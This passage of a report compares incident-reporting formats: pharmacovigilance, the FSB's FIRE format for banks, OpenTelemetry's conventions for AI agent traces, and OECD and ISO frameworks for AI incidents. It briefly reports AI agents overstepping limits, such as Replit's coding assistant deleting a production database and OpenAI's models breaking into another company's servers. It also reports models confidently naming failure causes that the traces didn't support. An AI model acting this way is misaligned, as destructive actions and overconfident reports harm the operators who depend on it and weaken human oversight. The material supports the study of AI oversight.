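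Even an accurate, complete report records only a suspicion. Tomás's jaundice might have come from viral hepatitis instead of Examplol. The doctor doesn't have to prove that the drug caused it, and if she waited for proof, she would probably never report the case.

### Why counting reports doesn't measure risk

The number of reports about a drug depends on how dangerous it is, how many people take it and what share of their reactions get reported. The table shows two hypothetical drugs that cause the same side effect.

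| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Reports | 300 | 60 |
| Patients | 3,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million patients | 100 | 600 |
| Share of cases reported | 5% | 30% |
| Actual cases per million patients | 2,000 | 2,000 |

Drugs A and B carry the same risk, but A has five times as many reports, and B has six times as many reports per patient. B's rate is higher because the drug is new and has been in the news, so doctors report a larger share of its cases. E2B can supply the first row, sales or prescription records can supply an estimate of the second, and usually nobody knows the fourth.

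Analysts can still look for unusual patterns. If 10 per cent of all reports about Examplol mention jaundice, compared with 1 per cent of reports about other drugs, somebody should read the Examplol cases closely. Analysts can make this comparison without knowing how many patients took each drug, but every report must use the same code for the same reaction, which is why E2B and MedDRA matter here. The comparison helps analysts decide which cases to investigate, but it doesn't measure the size of the risk.

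Sometimes the difference in report rates between drugs is too large for reporting habits to explain. Bayer withdrew the cholesterol drug cerivastatin in 2001 after reports of fatal muscle breakdown. FDA staff calculated 3.16 reported deaths per million US prescriptions, 16 to 80 times the rates for competing drugs with any reported deaths. At the time, companies and regulators still handled many reports on paper, so the case is stronger evidence for collecting reports than for the E2B format.

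The AstraZeneca Covid-19 vaccine is a better test of the electronic system. In early 2021 doctors in several European countries noticed rare blood clots, combined with low platelet counts, in recently vaccinated people. EMA's experts reviewed 86 cases, 18 of them fatal, that had reached EudraVigilance by 22 March. About 25 million people in the European Economic Area and the UK had received the vaccine by then. In April the experts concluded that the clots were a very rare side effect. No single country would have had many cases to examine.

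Side effect reporting is much weaker when the side effect is a common illness. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 because a clinical trial showed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many older people have heart attacks anyway, so few doctors would have blamed a painkiller for any particular one.

### Why banks wanted a common form

Suppose a cloud supplier fails, and a bank in Madrid and its subsidiaries in London and Singapore can't process payments for six hours. While the bank's engineers try to restore the service, other staff have to report what happened to three sets of authorities, on three forms with different deadlines.

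The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial authorities internationally, found that the authorities already asked for much of the same information in incident reports. It proposed a shared format in *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2023). Regulators and firms then spent 18 months designing it, and the FSB published the result in *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* (2025). The FSB's decisions have no legal force, so an authority can adopt all of FIRE, part of it or none.

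FIRE covers any operational incident, including cyberattacks, failed software updates and flooded data centres. It sorts 87 items into four groups, which roughly cover who is reporting, what happened, how bad it is and what caused it. Of these items, 48 are "essential" at some stage, and an authority may leave out the other 39.

A bank reports an incident in up to three phases, because at first it knows little and has more urgent work than reporting. The initial report needs only basic facts. An unofficial guide, *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange*, lists 19 items as essential in the initial report, 33 in the intermediate report and all 48 in the final one.

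FIRE separates the incident from its cause. Many older forms listed "phishing" as a type of incident, though phishing is a way into a system and the incident might be a data breach. Under FIRE, a bank can report the breach on the first day and add the phishing once investigators find the email. The same separation would work for a report on the refund at Ana's shop, where staff knew about the misdirected payment before they knew why the model had written the wrong order number.

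### A data model and some automatic checks

The FSB also published FIRE as a data model, a precise, machine-readable description of every field. It comes with an example in XBRL, a format many companies already use to file their accounts. An authority can use the XBRL version or build its own from the model. There is also a spreadsheet, but BIS's *Format for Incident Reporting Exchange (FIRE)* explains that it is for training, not actual reports.

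Software can check a report for contradictions before the bank sends it. For example, it should reject a final report on an incident that is still open. But it can't detect whether the bank has underestimated the number of customers affected.

One report can name several authorities as recipients, and an authority can record that it has forwarded the report to another. This would spare the Madrid bank some work if all three authorities were at the same reporting stage. They often won't be, because FIRE doesn't set common deadlines or define which incidents are serious enough to report.

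An authority that wants full alignment has to include every essential item, use compatible field types and the standard lists of options, and add no items of its own. The FSB says partial adoption still has some benefit, and it does, because a bank could fill in several differently labelled forms from one internal record. But the bank has to maintain another mapping for each authority that drops or adds fields.

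### FIRE and the EU's compulsory template

The EU had already written its own form. Its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) began applying to banks, insurers and other financial firms in January 2025, three months before the FSB finished FIRE. The implementing regulation, reproduced in Glama's *dora-its-incident-forms.json*, requires firms to use one template for the initial notification, intermediate report and final report on a major computer-related incident. Firms must send the initial notification within four hours of classifying the incident as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

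FIRE's designers compared their draft with existing and planned rules, and firms repeatedly cited DORA when they wanted something removed. The German Banking Industry Committee noted in GBIC (2024) that European lawmakers had dropped fields asking whether an incident had put a firm in breach of a contract or unable to meet its legal obligations. The FSB then removed its own scale for legal and regulatory impact. It also deleted a field for the vulnerabilities an attacker had exploited, after firms said that a similar field had been removed from DORA's draft. It kept a field for communications the bank had issued, though a similar one had been removed from DORA.

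The two forms therefore have much in common, but a bank can't use a FIRE report to meet its duties under DORA unless the EU allows it. Because DORA's template is legally binding and FIRE is a recommendation, most of the pressure to converge has so far been on FIRE.

### What firms and regulators disagreed about

The FSB received 16 responses to its consultation in late 2024. Most supported the aim, but firms worried about what they would have to put in writing. The German banks warned that a court might order a firm to hand over its reports. If the form asked a bank to guess whether it had broken a contract, that guess could become evidence against it, so the bank might write as little as possible.

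In its response, the FSSCC, the US financial industry's security council, raised a different concern, about authorities forwarding reports to each other. It described a company that reports an incident to two countries. One of them shares the report with a third country, which punishes the company for not reporting there too. Companies might then report everything everywhere to be safe, and authorities would have more reports but find it harder to tell which ones mattered.

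The FSB answered that authorities already protect confidential information and that legal protection is a matter for each country. But it cut 15 items and added three. Thirteen of the deleted items were for maximum or peak values, such as the highest possible loss, which firms could only have guessed during an incident. The deleted field on vulnerabilities would have been more useful, since it could have shown that several banks had the same weakness. A bank can still describe the weakness in free text, but somebody has to read the text to find it.

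Firms also disagreed that FIRE would be worth having even if nobody adopted it. The FSB had suggested that firms could still use it to translate between existing forms, but the Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) replied that the benefits depended on widespread and consistent adoption by regulators. The insurers' federation, GFIA, wanted the format limited to the minimum that authorities need.

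### Who had adopted FIRE by late 2026

Singapore and the United Kingdom were the clearest adopters, and neither had copied the whole format.

| Jurisdiction | Form | In use | Relation to FIRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | DORA template | Since January 2025 | Separate, with similar stages |
| Singapore | Revised national template | Since 1 February 2026 | Includes key elements |
| UK | One form for three regulators | From 18 March 2027 | Revised to align more closely |

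The Monetary Authority of Singapore added elements of FIRE to a template that financial firms already had to use, according to Rahmat Lim's *MAS issues circular on financial institution incident reporting* (2026). In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Bank of England first planned slightly different rules. After firms complained, the regulators agreed on one definition of an incident and one website for reports, according to the FCA's *Operational Incident and Third Party Reporting* (2026).

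Respondents to the consultation agreed more about having a standard form than about what it should contain. Almost 90 per cent of the 60 who answered the FCA's question about standardising reports were in favour, but only 55 per cent of those who answered the next question thought the FCA was collecting the right information at the right time. The regulators then shortened the form. About 90 per cent of the firms the FCA regulates will file a single short report with ten required questions, far fewer than FIRE's 48 essential items, even if the website fills in some details automatically.

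Larger and more important firms will update one longer report in three phases. They must send the first part within 24 hours of deciding that an incident is reportable, or within four hours of detecting it if they provide payment services. The last part is normally due 30 working days after they resolve the incident. They do not have to report near misses on this form.

Some firms wanted numerical thresholds like DORA's, so they would know exactly when to report. The FCA refused because its rules cover firms of very different sizes, and a failure that is trivial for a large bank could ruin a small one. Instead, a firm must report an incident if it reasonably believes the incident could, for example, cause consumers "intolerable" harm. Two firms could reasonably reach different conclusions about similar outages, so the number of reports will partly reflect how cautious firms are.

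Cost was another objection. The PRA's *PS7/26* (2026) reports that some firms had spent much more on complying with DORA than the PRA expected them to spend on the British rules. The PRA kept its estimates because the firms offered no new figures, but it simplified the form.

Under the British rules, every affected firm has to file its own report, even when the same supplier's failure affects them all. In 2025 more than 40 per cent of the cyber incidents reported to the FCA involved a third party, so this will happen often. FIRE's two fields for incident numbers both hold numbers that the reporting firm assigns for its own use. If a cloud supplier's failure stops payments at fifty banks, the regulator will receive fifty unrelated numbers and have to work out from the supplier names, dates and descriptions that the reports are about one event.

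## Agent traces: OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI

Agent traces can avoid the fifty banks' problem of unrelated incident numbers, because all the spans in a run can share one trace identifier, even across companies. The other fields are harder to share. Since April 2024 a working group in OpenTelemetry has been agreeing on names for the things AI agents do and publishing them as semantic conventions for generative AI. Anthropic, Microsoft and several monitoring vendors use these names in some of their products, but in August 2026 OpenTelemetry still labelled them as under development.

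### The refund run in OpenTelemetry's terms

Under the conventions, each span has an operation name, so that a program can sort the steps by kind.

| Operation | What the span covers | In the refund run |
|---|---|---|
| `invoke_agent` | One run of an agent | Everything from Ana's message to the payment |
| `chat` | One call to a model | The model reads the message and asks for two tools |
| `execute_tool` | One use of a tool | Looking up the order, then paying |
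| `plan` | The agent working out its steps | None, as this agent has no separate planning step |
| `invoke_workflow` | A sequence that a programmer fixed in advance | None, because the model chooses the steps |

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) points out that planning spans don't reveal a model's private reasoning, and that agent spans appear only if the agent's framework or an added library creates them.

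With the optional tool arguments switched on, the refund run might look like this, slightly shortened:

```
invoke_agent refund-desk
 │    gen_ai.conversation.id = "conv_881"
 ├─ chat example-model
 │    gen_ai.operation.name = "chat"
 │    gen_ai.provider.name = "example_ai"
 │    gen_ai.request.model = "example-model"
 │    gen_ai.response.model = "example-model-2026-02"
 │    gen_ai.usage.input_tokens = 1240
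 │    gen_ai.usage.output_tokens = 58
 ├─ execute_tool look_up_order
 │    gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"order": "4471"}
 └─ execute_tool issue_refund
      gen_ai.tool.call.arguments = {"order": "4471"}
```

The `gen_ai.response.model` field records the model that answered, which can be a more specific version than the one the shop requested. If the agent began swapping digits on the day the provider introduced a new version, the shop could see from this field that the two changes coincided.

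Providers often charge less for input text cached from an earlier call, but they don't all count it the same way. If 1,000 of 1,240 input tokens came from the cache, OpenAI's interface would report 1,240, while Anthropic's would report 240 and list the other 1,000 separately. Software that copied both figures into `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens` would make Anthropic's model appear to use far fewer input tokens. The conventions therefore include a guide to calculating Anthropic's figure, as Greptime's *How OpenTelemetry Traces LLM Calls, Agent Reasoning, and MCP Tools* (2026) explains. Software that can't easily get a count should leave the field out instead of guessing.

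The recorded provider name can also be wrong. Many companies offer their models through an interface copied from OpenAI's, so tracing software may record `openai` for another company's model. OpenTelemetry warns that the field reflects the software's best knowledge and may differ from the actual provider.

The conventions also define an event for recording evaluation results, with a score, a label and an explanation, but OpenTelemetry doesn't do the evaluating. The shop might have a second model rate how relevant each reply was. It could give Ana's run 0.95 out of 1, because she asked for a refund and the agent issued one. A rule that compared the order numbers would give the same run a score of 0. Both scores fit the field, so an outsider can't compare them without learning how each evaluator works.

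### Following a tool call into another company's software

Suppose the payment company offers its refund tool through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic published in 2024 for connecting agents to outside tools and data. The shop's software would record one trace of the call and the payment company's server would record another, with nothing to connect them.

The conventions for MCP deal with this by using the identifiers from W3C Trace Context. MCP messages can travel through a pipe between two programs on one computer, where there are no web headers, so the identifiers go inside the message itself:

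```
{"method": "tools/call",
 "params": {
   "name": "issue_refund",
   "arguments": {"order": "4471"},
   "_meta": {"traceparent":
     "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f68a1c0e7d95b2f4386-5d3a91c07be2f416-01"}}}
```

The payment server reads the last line and records its own span as a child of the shop's. Each company then holds part of one trace, and they could combine the parts after an incident. If the shop's agent framework has already created an `execute_tool` span for the call, the MCP software should add its details to that span, because a duplicate would make one refund look like two.

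### Three ways to handle prompts and outputs

By default, the conventions leave out what Ana and the model wrote. An operator can store the text on the span, which is convenient for debugging, but long messages may exceed the size limit, and anyone who can open the trace can read the text. The operator can instead store it elsewhere, with its own access rules and deletion dates, and put only a reference on the span. According to Greptime, OpenTelemetry recommends separate storage for sensitive data and for systems that produce a lot of telemetry.

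Storing messages separately from the trace would help the shop meet investigators' needs while protecting customers' privacy. A support engineer could see that the refund took 2.6 seconds without reading Ana's messages, while an investigator with permission could open them. But the trace's reference to the messages is useless once somebody deletes them, so the deletion date matters as much as the format.

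The conventions also define an optional event that stores a model call's complete input and output separately from the trace. Wang notes that OpenTelemetry doesn't yet support events in every programming language.

### The same run in two other vocabularies

OpenInference, which the monitoring company Arize AI maintains, is another set of names for AI traces. It also travels over OTLP, so a monitoring product can receive it without necessarily understanding it. The refund run would look roughly like this:

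```
refund-desk          openinference.span.kind = "AGENT"
 ├─ model call       openinference.span.kind = "LLM"
 │    llm.model_name = "example-model"
 │    llm.token_count.prompt = 1240
 ├─ look_up_order    openinference.span.kind = "TOOL"
 └─ issue_refund     openinference.span.kind = "TOOL"
      input.value = {"order": "4471"}
```

Some vendors have formats of their own. Solozobov (2026), in *Property-Level Reconstructability of Agent Decisions*, describes several, including the one in OpenAI's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. It has a separate type of span for agents, model calls, tools, safety checks and transfers to another agent. Without identifiers and times, the run might be:

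```
{"type": "agent", "name": "refund-desk"}
{"type": "generation", "model": "example-model",
 "usage": {"input_tokens": 1240, "output_tokens": 58}}
{"type": "function", "name": "look_up_order",
 "input": {"order": "4471"}}
{"type": "function", "name": "issue_refund",
 "input": {"order": "4471"}}
```

All three versions contain the same facts. Now suppose the shop has three agents, one for each vocabulary, and sends all their records to one database. Each agent has handled one refund, and the manager wants to know how many tokens the model read:

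```
SELECT SUM(gen_ai.usage.input_tokens)
FROM spans
WHERE gen_ai.request.model = 'example-model'
```

The database query should return 3,720, but it returns 1,240 because two of the three model calls lack the field `gen_ai.request.model`. The database gives no error message, since a query that matches fewer rows is still valid. Anhaia's *GenAI Semantic Conventions in 2026* gives the example of a dashboard that omits 40 per cent of spans for this reason.

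The same mistake that makes a token count wrong could do more harm in an investigation. After Ana's complaint, the shop would want to find every other refund that went to the wrong person. A search for `execute_tool` spans would cover only one of its three agents, so the staff might conclude that the problem was small.

Some tools make the gap easier to notice. Agent Health, a program for viewing agent traces, sorts spans by `gen_ai.operation.name` and puts any it can't sort this way in a category called "framework", according to OpenSearch's *Instrument Agent with OpenTelemetry*. The OpenInference records would still appear, but not as model calls.

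The vocabularies are moving closer together. Arize AI's *GenAI Conformance* describes an option to write OpenTelemetry's names as well as OpenInference's, and tests that check the result with Weaver, OpenTelemetry's checking tool. Writing both takes more storage but lets customers change their queries gradually, much as the software bridges did when OpenTelemetry replaced OpenTracing and OpenCensus. OpenLLMetry, an open-source collection of tracing libraries, extends OpenTelemetry to models from Anthropic, Cohere and others.

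### How the names changed

The working group began with the narrow task of naming the model, tokens and duration of a single model call. In late 2024, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for Generative AI systems* (2024) labelled the conventions "Experimental". They have changed in every release since version 1.37.

| Version | Main changes |
|---|---|
| 1.37 | `gen_ai.system` became `gen_ai.provider.name`; new fields for the whole chat history replaced one event per message |
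| 1.38 | Evaluation results and definitions of tools |
| 1.39 | MCP |
| 1.40 | Searches for documents, and cached tokens |
| 1.41 | Workflows, reasoning tokens, and the tool's name in the name of its span |

The change to chat history solved a problem for developers, who had found it hard to search and match up the stream of small events that a long conversation produced.

The renamed provider field caused a different problem. OpenTelemetry didn't want to break existing dashboards, so its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software that followed version 1.36 or earlier keep its old names unless the operator asks for the new ones. Both names are therefore in use. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, writes the old name, `gen_ai.system`, by default and the new one, `gen_ai.provider.name`, only if the operator opts in. A search for the new name misses OpenClaw's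 default records, even though OpenClaw is following OpenTelemetry's guidance.

In May 2026, OpenTelemetry created a separate repository for its generative AI conventions so that it could revise them without waiting for the rest of the project. Less than three weeks later, the repository had 123 open issues (OpenTelemetry, 2026). Version 1.42 of the main conventions then moved the definitions there and replaced the old pages with notices of the move.

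### Whether the conventions are finished

*OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions* (Shah, 2026) announced in June that the working group had made the conventions stable, which in OpenTelemetry means that developers can rely on the names. But Wang found on 21 August that the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Shah may have mistaken the move for a release. The announcement also describes `gen_ai.system` as part of the new standard, although OpenTelemetry had replaced that field several versions earlier.

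OpenObserve, a monitoring vendor, says that some parts of the conventions are more stable than others. This is true of individual fields, but it doesn't help much. In an earlier version of the rules for agent spans, the stable fields were general ones, such as the server's address and the type of error, and every field beginning with `gen_ai` was still in development.

A release may have followed in the autumn, but the status in August was a poor basis for a contract that requires "the OpenTelemetry standard". Such a contract would need to name a version and list the fields.

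### Export over OTLP and use of the shared names

Anthropic launched trace export for its Claude models as a public beta in October 2026 (Smith, *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack*, 2026). The traces go to the customer's existing monitoring tool, use OpenTelemetry's names and contain only metadata by default. Digital Matters' *Claude OpenTelemetry Tracing Is in Beta* (2026) adds that span names may still change.

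Customers can turn on tracing in two ways, which record different things. Anthropic's servers can send spans for every request, including spans for tools that Anthropic runs, such as web search. To record tools that run on their own side, customers have to switch on tracing in Anthropic's programming libraries. If the refund desk ran on Claude and the shop had switched on only the server option, its trace would show the model call but not the payment. With both options on, all the spans appear in one trace.

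Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, also sends data over OTLP but follows the conventions less closely. It fills in OpenTelemetry's fields for the model, conversation and tool, but its span names begin with `claude_code`, and it doesn't use the shared fields for tokens or agent names. Honeycomb gives its customers a mapping that fills in the missing fields. Anthropic says tracing in Claude Code is in beta and off by default.

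Microsoft's VS Code Copilot exports traces with OpenTelemetry's names. OpenAI's coding assistant, Codex, exports log events and metrics, as OpenTelemetry describes. Salesforce's *Export Agentforce Session Tracing Data (Beta)* describes an interface that returns its agents' session records in OpenTelemetry's format, which any OTLP collector can receive. That makes the records easy to move, but a customer would still have to check their field names before combining them with Copilot's traces.

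Model companies have little to lose from this kind of export. Anthropic earns money when customers use Claude, whichever product they use to monitor it, and a customer who can't see what an agent did may hesitate to give it more work. In the adoption rule, r is small and d is positive. A company that mainly sells a trace viewer with its own vocabulary has more to lose, because export makes it easier for customers to switch to another product.

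Datadog was among the first to support version 1.37, according to Greptime. Monitoring vendors can also influence which fields people fill in. Honeycomb's instructions for its view of agent runs require a conversation identifier and an agent name on every span, while OpenTelemetry requires them only when they are available. If the name is missing, Honeycomb shows the agent as "Unknown". A team that pays for this view therefore has a reason to supply both fields even when OpenTelemetry does not require them.

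### Who edits the conventions

OpenTelemetry's general governance applies to the conventions, but its limit on seats per company covers the project's committees, not the people who approve changes to a particular set of fields. In a 2024 planning discussion, Liudmila Molkova, who worked at Microsoft at the time, described a group of approvers who owned the generative AI files and suggested adding regular contributors (lmolkova, 2024). The volunteers included staff from Langtrace, which makes an AI tracing tool. Molkova also wrote an early introduction to the conventions with a colleague (Robbins and Molkova, 2025).

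This shows that Microsoft influenced the work, but not that it controlled it. Its competitors' products have their own sections in the conventions, including a particularly detailed one for OpenAI, and a provider can add fields under its own name. A bigger concern may be that investigators have little reason to volunteer. The group first standardised durations and token counts, which developers and monitoring vendors need. Investigators would want to know who approved an action, but none of the operations in the table above covers human approval.

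The Agentic AI Foundation has limited control over agent traces. The Linux Foundation launched it in December 2025 with three donated projects: Anthropic's MCP, OpenAI's format for instructions to coding agents, and an open-source agent from the payments company Block. OpenTelemetry belongs to a different part of the Linux Foundation, the CNCF, and keeps the conventions for MCP traces in its own repository. The Agentic AI Foundation's board decides on budgets and new projects, while MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions about the protocol. Those maintainers can make it easier or harder to pass trace identifiers between companies, but they don't choose the names of the trace fields.

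### Whether a trace reveals where a mistake began

A trace can follow the conventions perfectly and still not help anyone find the cause of a failure. In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) measured this with 312 generated traces of agents that updated tickets, documents and orders. In 216 of them, one component chose a valid reference that was wrong for the task, much as the model at Ana's shop wrote the number of somebody else's order. Several steps later, the software used that reference to update the wrong record. The update succeeded, and a final check then found the mismatch.

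Five language models had to decide whether each run had failed and, if so, which step introduced the mistake. They received each run in several versions. One version contained everything except the answers, and others kept only general fields that OpenTelemetry or OpenInference can express. The detection score in the table, F1, falls when a model misses failures or raises false alarms.

| Version of the trace | Detection score | Correct step identified |
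|---|---|---|
| Full | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
| OpenTelemetry or OpenInference fields | 99.5–100% | 0.5% at most |

With the reduced fields, the models nearly always blamed the step where the damage became visible. A second experiment removed one kind of information at a time. Without the content of the decision (the reference a component had selected), no model identified a single correct step. Removing the records that linked references to real objects lowered accuracy by 19 to 80 percentage points, depending on the model.

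The study is better evidence of what a trace loses without decision content than of whether OpenTelemetry's conventions are adequate. Zhu and Pu used the same reduced set of fields for both vocabularies and left that content out, but an operator can choose to record messages and tool arguments. The detection scores also overstate how well the reduced traces reveal failures, because every run ended with a check that reported the mismatch. Nothing at Ana's shop compared the payment with her message, so her trace would have looked like a success.

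Even with the full text, the models identified the decisive step in only 9.6 to 24.3 per cent of 218 failure traces from three existing agent systems. They identified it in none of the traces when Zhu and Pu removed the content.

They also tested whether the models would admit when they couldn't tell which step had caused a failure. Some pairs of traces looked identical even though different steps were responsible. In the more detailed of these pairs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Qwen 3.7 Max named a step every time, while Claude Opus 5 did so in 12.5 per cent of cases. Telling the models to rule out other explanations before answering helped Claude and both OpenAI models, but not DeepSeek or Qwen. A team that asks an AI to fill in the "suspected causes" line of an incident record could get a confident answer that the trace doesn't support.

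Solozobov asked a wider set of questions about six vendor formats. A program checked whether an example trace in each format contained seven kinds of information: the agent's inputs, the policy it was following, who operated it, what it had permission to do, its reasoning, its action and the state of the system afterwards. Partial information earned half a point.

| Format | Score | Gaps apart from reasoning |
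|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock Agents | 85.7% | None |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | 85.7% | None |
| LangSmith | 71.4% | State afterwards |
| Anthropic tool use | 71.4% | Policy |
| OpenTelemetry, as used by Google's Vertex | 42.9% | Policy, permission, state afterwards |
| MCP | 42.9% | Policy, operator; partial inputs and state afterwards |

This is thin evidence for ranking the formats. Solozobov used one handmade example for each, and also wrote both the list of questions and the program. A different example of an OpenTelemetry trace might have scored much higher. But all six examples had complete information about the action and lacked the model's reasoning. Solozobov also used public information to reconstruct a July 2025 incident in which the coding assistant of the software company Replit deleted a production database. Again, an investigator could establish what the assistant did, but not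 on whose authority or why.

### Why companies leave the contents out

Model providers often withhold reasoning. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning and cited competitive advantage as one reason. A competitor can train a model on another model's outputs, and detailed reasoning is especially useful for this. OpenTelemetry has a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning, but a customer can't record the reasoning text if the provider never sends it.

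The fear of copying doesn't justify leaving out the rest of a trace. The shop already receives the model's replies and runs the tools itself, so the provider reveals nothing new if the shop keeps a record of both.

Privacy is a stronger reason, because the text belongs partly to people like Ana. Anthropic's Cowork, an assistant for office work, also exports only metadata unless the customer turns on content capture. Digital Matters advises web agencies to get a client's written agreement before sending prompts and replies to a monitoring vendor. A short retention period and separate storage would reduce the risk while still leaving an investigator something to examine.

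Companies may also worry about creating evidence against themselves. In May 2025 a US court hearing The New York Times' copyright case against OpenAI ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A shop that never records customers' messages has less to hand over in a lawsuit, but if a customer mistypes an order number, the shop also lacks the original message, which would be the best proof of the mistake.

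These are all reasons to leave fields empty, not to reject the common names, so the format is more likely to be adopted with missing data than to stall. A vendor can truthfully advertise support for OpenTelemetry while its default settings omit the order number that explains the accident.

### If AI can write the mappings

A common vocabulary might matter less if AI could translate between all the existing ones. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (November 2026) describes a test of a similar approach, in which a team of AI agents studies a framework for building AI applications, proposes where to add tracing and writes the code. Weaver then checks the resulting telemetry against the conventions, and engineers review both the plan and the code. Developers otherwise have to do this work for each new framework and update the code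 whenever the framework changes.

The same skills could let a monitoring company read every vendor's format without asking anyone to change. That would also make it easier for customers to leave vendors that use their own vocabularies. Automatic translation may well be good enough for a dashboard of costs and delays.

Translation between formats helps less in an incident investigation, because even a perfect translator can't supply an order number that nobody recorded. For example, Fiddler, a monitoring vendor that converts Claude Code's spans to its own schema, reports that the spans don't contain the model's replies, which appear only in Claude Code's log records. Translation can also produce a wrong value without causing an error, as when software copies Anthropic's token count without adding the cached tokens.

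OpenTelemetry's agents needed the conventions as a guide to what to write, and Weaver needed them to check the result. AI therefore makes it easier both to adopt a standard and to avoid one. Which effect is stronger probably depends on whether customers need records that others can check or only charts for their own use.

### Logging under the AI Act and ISO/IEC 24970

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and support monitoring by both the provider and the organisation using it. The EU has postponed this requirement to December 2027 at the earliest. It will apply to most agents that screen job applicants but probably not to an agent that issues refunds.

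The Act does list minimum log contents for one kind of system, those that identify people remotely, for example by matching faces on camera footage. These systems must log when each use began and ended, which database was searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. They repeat the same few steps, so legislators could specify in advance what to log. An agent may take different steps every time, and for agents the Act describes only what the logs are for.

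A default OpenTelemetry trace would probably serve those purposes badly. Model names and token counts wouldn't show that a hiring agent had rejected applicants because of gaps in their employment. A provider could comply by recording the relevant facts in its own format, so it has little legal reason to adopt the shared names.

ISO/IEC 24970, a standard on logging in AI systems that ISO and the IEC have been drafting, might supply some of the missing detail. They sent a draft to national standards bodies in 2025. It covers what a logging system should be able to do and includes an information model of the kinds of event to record and how they relate. European standards bodies have also worked on it, because the AI Act needs a technical standard for record keeping. If the EU cites the finished text, companies that follow it will be presumed to comply with the Act's record-keeping requirements.

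An information model is more abstract than a list of field names, so two companies could follow the same one and still record the model's name under different fields, such as `gen_ai.request.model` and `llm.model_name`. To make their logs comparable, someone would have to map ISO's events to OpenTelemetry's fields and decide which optional fields a high-risk system must fill in. OpenTelemetry's engineers could write the mapping, but only regulators or large customers could require companies to fill in those fields.

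## AI incident records: the OECD framework, the ISO draft and the legal forms

Several organisations have listed the facts that an AI incident record should contain, but companies rarely have to supply them. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries that coordinates economic policy, published a common list in early 2025. The standards bodies ISO and IEC plan to turn that list into an international standard by October 2027. The EU and California have written their own reporting rules. When OpenAI's models broke into another company's servers in July 2026, lawyers disagreed about whether any of those rules required OpenAI to report the break-in.

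### From a spreadsheet to 6,173 reports

The AI Incident Database began as a spreadsheet in 2018, and its founders first had to decide what to call the entries. They chose "incidents" because "accidents" would have left out intentional harm, "vulnerabilities" are not events, and "crashes" was too specific. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, McGregor (2026), who runs the non-profit behind the database, explained this choice to a workshop at the US standards agency NIST. Anyone can submit a report to the database. People review it, and then people and software classify it.

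The database held 6,173 reports in May 2026. A report is usually one article about an incident, and several can cover the same incident, so there are fewer incidents than reports. As with counts of reported drug side effects, neither number measures risk, because both also depend on how widely people use AI. McGregor gives the example of self-driving cars, which can have more accidents in total while becoming safer per mile.

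He doesn't expect one database to cover everything. AI can be used for almost anything, so its failures also concern people who track software flaws, data breaches, dangerous products and online abuse. By his count, about seven organisations track AI or algorithmic incidents, and dozens of others work in neighbouring fields. He would like many databases with different purposes to share their data. They would need some fields in common, or somebody would have to write a mapping for every pair of databases.

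### The OECD's 29 criteria

The OECD built its list of criteria for reporting AI incidents from four existing resources: the AI Incident Database, its own scheme for classifying AI systems, its website for product recalls, and its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects incidents from news reports. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, found 88 possible criteria in these resources, kept the ten that appeared in at least three, and added 19 that filled gaps.

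Seven of the 29 criteria are compulsory. A reporter has to give a title, a description, the AI system's role in the event, some information about themselves, supporting material, the severity and the type of harm. The date, the country, the name of the system and the company that made or used it are optional.

Ana could probably fill in the seven compulsory fields for her €240 refund. She would tick "economic/property" for the harm and "incident" for the severity, and attach her emails with the shop. She might not know which model the shop used or whether a person had approved the payment. The OECD wants anyone to be able to report, so it makes sense not to require facts that only the shop has. But the shop's own report would also count as complete without them. An authority can make more fields compulsory, and Perset and colleagues expect some to do so.

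Many of the fields use fixed lists of answers, which makes reports easier to compare. For example, the autonomy field has four levels, from a system that only advises a person to one that acts without a person involved. The refund agent would get the highest level. Causes are harder to compare because the reporter ticks a box to say that the training data, the model or an interaction between several AI systems contributed, then briefly explains how.

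The list lacks some useful fields. It has the date an incident first occurred, but not the date somebody noticed it or the date it ended. It also has no incident ID and no field for linking reports, though a reporter could put such details under "additional information".

There is little sign that any company steered this work to its own advantage. The co-chairs of the expert group came from the European Commission, NIST, the US AI Safety Institute and a Slovenian research institute. People from IBM and Microsoft contributed, as did trade unions and civil society groups. Companies also had little reason to fight over the framework, since it doesn't require anyone to report. Perset and colleagues wanted countries to agree on the fields before setting up their own systems, because later changes would be expensive. The EU's form for bank outages came into use before the international format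 was ready, which suggests they were right to hurry.

### What the ISO draft adds and leaves out

In spring 2025 the OECD asked the joint ISO and IEC committee on AI to turn the framework into a standard. Work on the standard, ISO/IEC 25870, began that July. Its editor, Garris of NIST, gives its target date as 19 October 2027 in *Role of ISO/IEC 25870*. In May 2026 it was still a working draft, with four stages left.

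The draft then had 36 data elements in five categories: administrative information, the incident, the AI system, analysis of the incident, and other information. The incident category is the largest and describes the harm. Garris says the draft should stay compatible with the OECD's list, so an authority that has adopted the 29 criteria shouldn't have to discard its old records.

The definitions differ, though. The OECD calls an event an incident if it caused harm and a hazard if it could plausibly have done so. The ISO draft uses "AI incident" for both. If shop staff had spotted the wrong order number and stopped the payment, the event would be a hazard under the OECD definition and an incident under the ISO draft. A program could convert the ISO record to the OECD format only if the record showed whether harm had occurred. Two countries using different definitions could also publish very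 different numbers of "incidents" from the same events.

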